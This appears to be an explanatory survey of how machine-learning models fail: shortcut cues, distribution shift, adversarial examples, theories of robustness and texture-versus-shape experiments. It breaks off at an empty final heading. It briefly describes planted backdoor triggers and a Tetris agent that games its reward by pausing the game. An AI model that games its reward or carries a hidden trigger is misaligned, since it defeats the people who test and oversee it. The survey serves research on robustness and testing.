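# How machine-learning systems fail: systematic biases and weaknesses, and how they are found

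## Learned systems and the ways they can fail

Machine learning produces programs, called models, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Models now match faces, read medical scans, steer cars, play board games and answer questions in ordinary language, and on many of these tasks they score as well as people or better. They still make mistakes, and many of these follow a pattern. A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs for an identifiable reason. The study of failure modes borrows from the older fields of statistics, which covers how well a rule fitted to one set of data works on another, and security, which covers what an opponent could make a system do.

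In this report, a cue is any property of an input that a model can use to reach its output, such as shape, colour or word order. A bias is any systematic tendency to err in one direction or to depend on one kind of cue, including unfairness to a group of people. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from earlier human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed the bias, because the name of an all-women college was also a cue to an applicant's gender.

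### How a model learns

In supervised learning, developers collect examples and attach the right answer, or label, to each. The model starts as a fixed structure containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters, with random values. Then a loop begins. The model produces an output for an example. A loss function compares that output with the label and returns a number, larger for a worse error. An optimiser, the procedure that does the adjusting, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training aims to make the average loss over all n examples small:

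(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an example, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. The formula doesn't measure how the model reaches a right answer, so two rules that give the same outputs on the examples have the same loss, even if they would behave very differently on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the rule a model learns depends on the combination of its structure, the data, the loss and the optimiser.

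A model could also reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so developers hold some of the data back and test on that. They usually choose the held-out part at random, so both parts have the same source and mix (statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). A good score on this test rules out pure memorising, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on data from anywhere else. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to the random shuffle, which they call "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and careful shuffling gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also removed information about which features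 stay the same from one writer to the next.

Learned systems do two broad kinds of work. A perception system turns an input into a label or a measurement: "cow", or the width of a tumour in millimetres. A decision system turns an input into an action or a verdict, such as braking, moving a game piece or rejecting an application. Developers train many decision systems by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts towards behaviour that increases the reward. The reward takes the place of the loss, with the same gap between the score and the system's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game, since a paused game is never lost. The two kinds of system often form a chain, so errors in a car's camera software carry over into its braking decisions.

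### A rule that scores 95%

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment about cows and camels. As a numerical example, suppose there are 500 pictures of each animal. In 950 of the 1,000 pictures, cows are on grass and camels are on sand. The other 50 are exceptions, with 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 95% of the pictures overall but wrong for all 50 exceptions.

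Suppose a second rule goes by the shape of the animal and is right 94% of the time on any background, with errors when animals are far away or half hidden. If we choose the rule with fewer errors, we choose the background rule, which makes 50 errors while the shape rule makes 60. A held-out test from the same source would confirm the choice.

The background rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training and test data but not on the task people had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately produced one by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the positions varied, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Nothing in the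 training pictures marked shape as the intended answer; only the people running the test expected it. This may be why shortcuts have been hard to define formally. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified definition, though the existing ones agree that a shortcut is easy to learn.

A shortcut does damage under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. If half the pictures in use are exceptions, the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 94%. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image classifier missed cows on a beach. They then measured the effect with camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier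 mislabelled 19.06% of animal pictures from the places it had trained on and 41.04% from new places in the same region, with much the same mix of species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new places, so the wider background cannot be the whole explanation.

Worst-group accuracy reveals such failures before the data change. The tester divides the cases into groups and reports accuracy on the group where the model does worst. That accuracy is 0% for the background rule and 94% for the shape rule. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a real version of the cow example by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. A standard network's accuracy averaged 97.3% on the test but was 60.0% on its worst group.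 Another task was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits, and few of the blond people in the data were men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Unlike the simple background rule, these networks had classified practically every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, so even a group-by-group check of the training data would have found nothing wrong. They had evidently memorised the rare cases (only 56 training pictures showed waterbirds on land) without learning a usable rule from them. Training methods that are given the groups can do much better, though someone must first identify those groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists one such method with 91.4% accuracy on the worst bird group and 93.5% on average.

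Models trained on much larger and more varied data still rely on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. They collected 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and generated new pictures containing them. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50.0% of those with a misleading cue, where guessing would have given about 41%. The researchers drew the cues from another model's errors and kept only those that lowered accuracy by 30 points or more in at least one of three models, so the result is good evidence that models depend on such cues but doesn't reliably show how often this matters in daily use. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) is motivated by the concern that such models may rely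 on the background even when the object is absent.

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of error a system makes. For a system that searches a database of faces, one important measure is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. If 100,000 such people pass a station's camera in a day, even a rate of 0.1% produces 100 false matches.

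### The average case and the worst case

Ordinary testing estimates a system's average performance on the inputs that happen to turn up, but an attacker can choose the inputs. Someone who finds a single picture that defeats a face-recognition gate can present it every morning, however rarely such a picture would occur by chance.

Random testing is nearly useless against failures of this kind. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have a chance of just under 0.1% of exposing it. Security evaluation therefore replaces the average loss on x with the largest loss on any permitted alteration x′:

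average over (x, y) of the maximum of L(f(x′), y), for all x′ within distance ε of x

The added maximum makes the quantity far harder to measure. A few hundred or a few thousand samples usually give a decent estimate of an average, but finding a maximum requires a search, which can miss it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the robustness found by even a strong attack as an upper bound, since the attack may have missed a failure. Carlini and colleagues consider such searches useful even when no attacker is expected, because a system that a determined opponent cannot make fail is unlikely to fail by chance.

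### Adversarial examples, backdoors and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Tests limit the size of the alteration with a perturbation budget, written ε. For photographs, the limit may be a change of 8 steps per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget.

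Limiting attackers to small changes makes experiments clean but the opponent somewhat artificial, as Carlini and colleagues concede. A criminal disguising malware can change as much of the file as he likes, as long as the malware still works. An attacker may not need to alter an input at all to defeat a decision system. He can instead use an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing or acting trained to make one particular agent fail.

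A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a road-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign carried a special sticker. Such a model can score normally on its held-out test because the test pictures do not contain the sticker.

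A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because, without it, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Hiding the internals gives limited protection because an attack built against one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. An attacker can therefore develop the attack on their own model. Carlini and colleagues also want every defence to face an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence and sets out to beat it. They take this rule from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything about the method except the key.

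### Failures with and without an attacker

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorted failures into two classes. In an intentional failure, an adversary subverts the system to get a wrong output, extract private training data or steal the model. In an unintentional failure, no adversary is involved, and the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. They listed eleven intentional failure modes, including altered inputs, corrupted training data and backdoors, and six unintentional ones, including reward loopholes, distribution shift and ordinary image corruption such as fog or noise.

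By their count, seven of the eleven attacks involve no breach of access in the traditional sense. The attacker uses the system as an ordinary user would, so passwords and permissions are no obstacle. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a successor to the list for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with the help of other software. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven modes to that list. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

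The division between accidental and deliberate failures is useful for assigning responsibility but less reliable as a guide to causes. A classifier that identifies cows by their background fails in the same way whether a cow wanders onto a beach or somebody spreads sand under it to hide it. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in *Odyssey*. After Tumblr began to filter adult pictures automatically in 2018, some users got theirs through by adding innocuous and incongruous material to the post.

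Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the connection a mathematical form. Add random noise of strength σ to each of the numbers that make up a picture, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, whose boundary between two answers is flat, the nearest error lies at distance

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

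where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In a small colour picture made of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of 1% under random noise thus implies an error more than 20 times closer, for anyone who looks in the right direction. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but the image classifiers that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the same relation.

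For small changes to images, then, accidental and deliberate errors seem to come from the same weakness, so a fix for one should help with the other. This argument does not apply to everything on the 2019 list. The trigger for a well-made backdoor almost never occurs by chance, and model theft has no accidental equivalent.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these failures in several ways, and each way suits a different question.

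| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Theory | Under what assumptions must a model fail, and by how much? |
| Controlled experiment | Which cue changes the output when everything else stays the same? |
| Attack search | How small a change is enough to cause an error? |
| Planted fault | Can an inspector find a hidden fault that the experimenter put there? |
| Physical trial | Does a failure found on a computer survive real light, distance and movement? |
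| Official measurement | How often do actual products err, and on whom? |
| Incident record | Which failures have happened in service, and with what harm? |
| Test of a defence | How much protection is left when the attacker knows the defence? |

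## What theory says about why learned systems are fragile

Researchers first suspected that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks are too close to linear. Researchers have since proposed explanations based on the data, the training procedure, the way a network stores information, and its size. Most of these explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies, such as cleaner data or a bigger model, and a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

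### Many small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every number that has a positive weight and lower every number that has a negative one. The output then shifts by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With random changes of the same size, most of the pushes cancel out. If all the weights have size m, the typical shift is only ε · m · √n.

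A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains n = 150,528 numbers, and √n is about 388. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which in one of Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstrations corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit picture can record. Random noise then moves the output by about 0.03, while the matched change moves it by about 10.5, although a person can't see either change in the picture.

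Adversarial changes to an image can fool even very simple models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. People can see that change but still read the digits easily. For deep networks, they replaced the weights with the slope of the loss at the given picture. This crude attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits, and they took its success as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly.

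The argument has two weak points. First, a shift of 10.5 matters only if the model's normal outputs are not much larger, and those outputs would also grow with n if ordinary pictures lined up with the weights as closely as the attack does. Second, deep networks are not exactly linear around a picture. Many are made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many pieces, more than a random path does. The path therefore doesn't lie within a single linear piece, but the pieces could still have similar slopes, which would fit the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues measured.

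### Useful cues that break easily

Why would a model give weight to thousands of faint signals in the first place? According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, it does so because the signals help. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

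average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if the same holds, for some positive γ, after the worst allowed change δ:

average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ordinary training uses any useful feature to lower the loss, whether or not the feature is robust.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, every label in the resulting training set looked wrong. A new network trained only on this set correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

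The visible content may have correlated slightly with those labels, because the researchers had picked the target classes at random. In a harder version, each class had one fixed wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%, so the alterations must have carried information about the target classes.

The researchers also tried removing the fragile cues. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on examples altered to fool the network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the training picture. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. When they made the pictures with a standard network instead, the classifier was accurate but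 had almost no robustness. The data alone can therefore determine whether ordinary training produces a robust model, although the researchers needed a robust model to make the better data.

If different networks rely on the same fragile cues, that would also explain why attacks made for one network often transfer to another. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the "mislabelled" pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

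Some attacks don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples from which no model can learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the fragile cues are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of meaningful cues, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, removing them as a defense also removes real information.

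### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where that loss is unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong cue matches the class 95% of the time. Many weak cues (for example, 10,000) are each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1.

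A single weak cue is right about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of +0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker changes every number by 0.06, the mean moves to −0.03 and the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong cue, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes.

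Tsipras and colleagues proved that robust accuracy on this task can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong cue is wrong and the weak cues are right. An attacked case with a correct strong cue looks exactly like one of these cases from the opposite class, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier with a 1% ordinary error rate can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked cases that look like them. Those make up 95% of attacked cases, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue has 95% accuracy on both measures.

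More data cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it is in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real images, where adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when examples were few but reduced it on the full datasets. Their model assumes, however, that no cue is both robust and nearly perfect. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate, and adversarial training finds that classifier while ordinary training does not. The theorem does not establish which of the two tasks is more like classifying photographs.

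### Why training settles for the easiest cue

In that model, ordinary training at least picks the better predictor. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that training can also pick a worse predictor because it is easier to learn. They measured a cue's difficulty by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes with that cue alone. A linear cue, where high values mean one class and low values the other, needs one piece. A cue along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

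Their networks received 50 numbers per example, one linear cue and 49 five-band cues. Any one of these was enough for perfect accuracy, but the networks used only the linear cue. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, and scrambling the other 49 had no effect. The networks were able to learn the five-band cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the linear cue.

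They found the same with pictures of the digit zero above a car or the digit one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, though one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Next they made the easy cue unreliable, right only 95% of the time, and kept the harder cues perfect. The networks still relied on the easy cue and scored about 94–95% on the test. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions, much as the waterbird networks did.

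Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, given a linear cue and a three-band cue, learns to rely on the linear cue and largely ignores the other. In a three-band cue, one class occupies the middle band and the other occupies both ends. As the cue rises, the middle class becomes more likely and then less likely, so on average the label doesn't move with the cue. The first training steps therefore barely change the weights on the three-band cue, while they push the weights on the linear cue steadily in one direction. Once the linear cue has brought the loss close to zero, there is little error left from which to learn the three-band cue.

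The resulting model depends on one number when it could have used fifty, so an attacker only has to change that one. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training solved the problem on these datasets.

These tasks are artificial, and the cues in real photographs are not already ranked by difficulty. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that researchers rely on such data because they lack a general definition of a feature. The paper supplies one, but its results also concern networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) makes a related point about fairness: if one group's examples are harder for a model to learn than another's, this bias can widen the accuracy gap even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

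*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models what happens later in training as a game in which each training example is a player. A player's strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the correct cue, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and the game has two stable outcomes, one for the shortcut and one for the correct cue.

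The shortcut starts with an advantage over the correct cue if it explains more of the variation in the data. In a set of coloured digits where colour matched the label 90% of the time, colour explained 25.4% of the variation and digit class explained 16.6%. Under the paper's assumptions, a model trained on all examples at once ends up relying on the shortcut, while a model trained on small random batches ends up relying on the correct cue, because the randomness can switch the outcome. An experiment on the coloured digits gave the same results.

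The proof relies on strong assumptions, requiring two separate subnetworks and exactly two cues per example. It is also an incomplete explanation, since shortcuts are still common even though small random batches are standard practice. The paper acknowledges that a shortcut learned too thoroughly at the start is very difficult to reverse. On the coloured digits, adding random noise to the training data, which some people do as a precaution, made the network depend more on colour.

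### Storing more features than there is room for

A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more than 20 features in it by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This usually works because only a few features are present in any one input. But the features interfere with each other, because each active feature slightly activates those it overlaps with.

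Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If an attacker activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2, the feature receives 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 and appears fully present, though nothing in the input corresponds to it. The linear argument therefore also applies to features inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to attack when they represent more features than they have units. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped at an arrangement where features sit in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which teaches networks to resist attacks, reduced the packing. In these toy networks, then,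 packing and vulnerability influence each other.

In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could break the classifier's internal activity down into separate features. This worked better for adversarially trained versions, which suggests that they have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples but accept that their results allow for other causes.

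Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a task where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by search closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% when the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way. Without compression, when every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

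This shows that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, that vulnerability requires superposition. Results from their own image classifiers suggest that other causes matter too. When they forced ten classes through 2 dimensions, the overlaps accurately predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes (a correlation of 0.89), but with 10 dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16.

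*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) links the reduction in superposition under adversarial training to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 toy features strong and 70 weak, multiplying them by 6.0 and 0.2 respectively. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, including two where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the network had less need to overlap them.

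The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is an easy test of it. At the experiment's sparsest setting, the attacker's budget is about five times the size of an active weak feature, so a network could hardly have gained from keeping such features. In a photograph, nobody can specify in advance which features are robust and which are fragile.

### How large a smooth model must be

If robustness means storing fewer features in the same space, a larger network might be able to keep them all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a minimum size for a network to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. A small constant guarantees that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output.

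Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. The labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the model fits the training data so closely that its average squared error is below σ² by an amount g. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ C · (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

for some constant C. About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping it constant takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

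The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is therefore unlikely to fit random labels. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

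The theorem gives the size a model needs for a smooth fit, but doesn't guarantee that a model of that size will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters, but ordinary training might not find anything like it. The theorem also depends on the noise, because without it a small model might be both smooth and perfectly accurate. The bound doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. The theorem concerns the fit to training data and the steepest slope anywhere, whereas robust accuracy counts errors near real test pictures. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these an open problem.

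"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with practice in a discussion it describes as "highly speculative". The law suggests that a robust network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, would need 1 to 10 million parameters, if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

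Later papers test how far the law's assumptions can be relaxed. Bubeck and Sellke's proof required weights of limited size, and they found three-layer networks that break the law without that limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds for common two-layer networks without the limit, up to a logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) weakens the isoperimetry condition but adds a condition on the model's capacity. However, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), the result most relevant to real data, finds that about n parameters may be enough for general distributions. The factor of d therefore depends on a property that nobody has established for photographs.

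### Is fragility inevitable?

None of these results shows that every learned system must be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that resists small changes to its input, although ordinary training does not favor such a function. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict, but only when accuracy exceeds what the robust cue alone allows.

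A more general argument comes from high-dimensional geometry. If a classifier makes any errors, and the inputs are spread out as isoperimetry requires, then most inputs lie close to an error. This would apply to every classifier, including people. Yet people, who also make mistakes, still recognise a digit or a dog after changes that make a network misclassify it. Either natural pictures don't meet the assumption, or the errors it guarantees are too far away for changes of this size to reach.

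Human vision is weaker evidence against the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle cues that people disregard. On that view, disregarding those cues makes people more robust but less accurate.

The comparison also favours people. Researchers choose the permitted changes because people barely notice them, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". Researchers also usually build the attacks against networks, by following the slope of the network's loss. Nobody can compute that slope for a human brain, so anyone searching for the worst input to human vision would have much less information.

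## Experiments on which visual cues a model uses

Theory predicts that a model will learn useful cues, and often the easiest ones, but not which cues a particular model will use. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show this either, because the cues agree. A picture of a cat has a cat's outline and fur, and usually its colours. Experimenters therefore have to separate the cues. They can make two cues point to different answers, or remove one and measure how much accuracy falls. Researchers have tried both methods on the same standard network and drawn opposite conclusions.

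### Setting shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used images whose shape and texture suggested different categories, so either category was a defensible answer. The researchers took 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They combined these using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

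They showed the images to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters. All four networks had trained on ImageNet and had classified every source picture correctly. The whole series of experiments involved 97 people. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

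The score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Simpler tests had also suggested that the networks rely on texture, since they did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. But the networks had never seen a drawing in training, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. The conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces that problem.

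To find out whether the preference for texture was built into the network, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of pictures when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted version. Small patches are often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures, so training on them does little to make a network learn whole outlines.

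Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also concluded that the data matter most. Networks trained on large letters built from small copies of another letter learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They then tested augmentation, the changes developers routinely make to training pictures to add variety. Developers usually train on a random crop of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often destroys an object's outline but keeps its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. With random crops of at least 64% of the picture, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changes to the network's design or training objective had smaller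 effects.

One weakness of the shape bias score is that it leaves out images on which a network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. In their results, the network with a shape bias of 19.5% gave the shape answer on 11.7% of the images, the texture answer on 48.4%, and neither on the remaining 40%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the conflict images:

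- The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer might not depend on texture alone.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, background included, while the shape occupied only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from everywhere in the picture therefore received more evidence for the texture.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged anyone who was unsure towards shape.

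They also objected to the idea behind the test. When two cues conflict, a model may follow one simply because it is more conspicuous, and might not need that cue on ordinary pictures. So they suppressed one cue at a time and divided the accuracy on the altered pictures by the accuracy on the originals. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names.

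| Share of accuracy kept | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape, while people kept 76% of theirs without local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the model's 28% without changing its basic design, which fits what Hermann and colleagues found.

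The comparison between cues is less reliable than the table suggests, because the experiment removed more of the shape than of the texture. By the paper's own measures, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network may have kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing partly because half the texture was still there. Shuffling also creates block edges that no photograph contains, so the network may have done worse partly because the pictures were unfamiliar. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their results are good evidence that the network depends on local detail, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on texture.

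One advantage of the method is that it works on pictures with no obvious shape to set against another cue. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets from each of three fields. On everyday photographs, shuffling hurt accuracy by far the most. On medical images, removing colour was generally the most harmful, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. On satellite images, smoothing hurt accuracy on all five datasets, presumably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Results from everyday photographs are therefore a poor guide to which cues a model for skin lesions relies on.

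### What the dispute leaves standing

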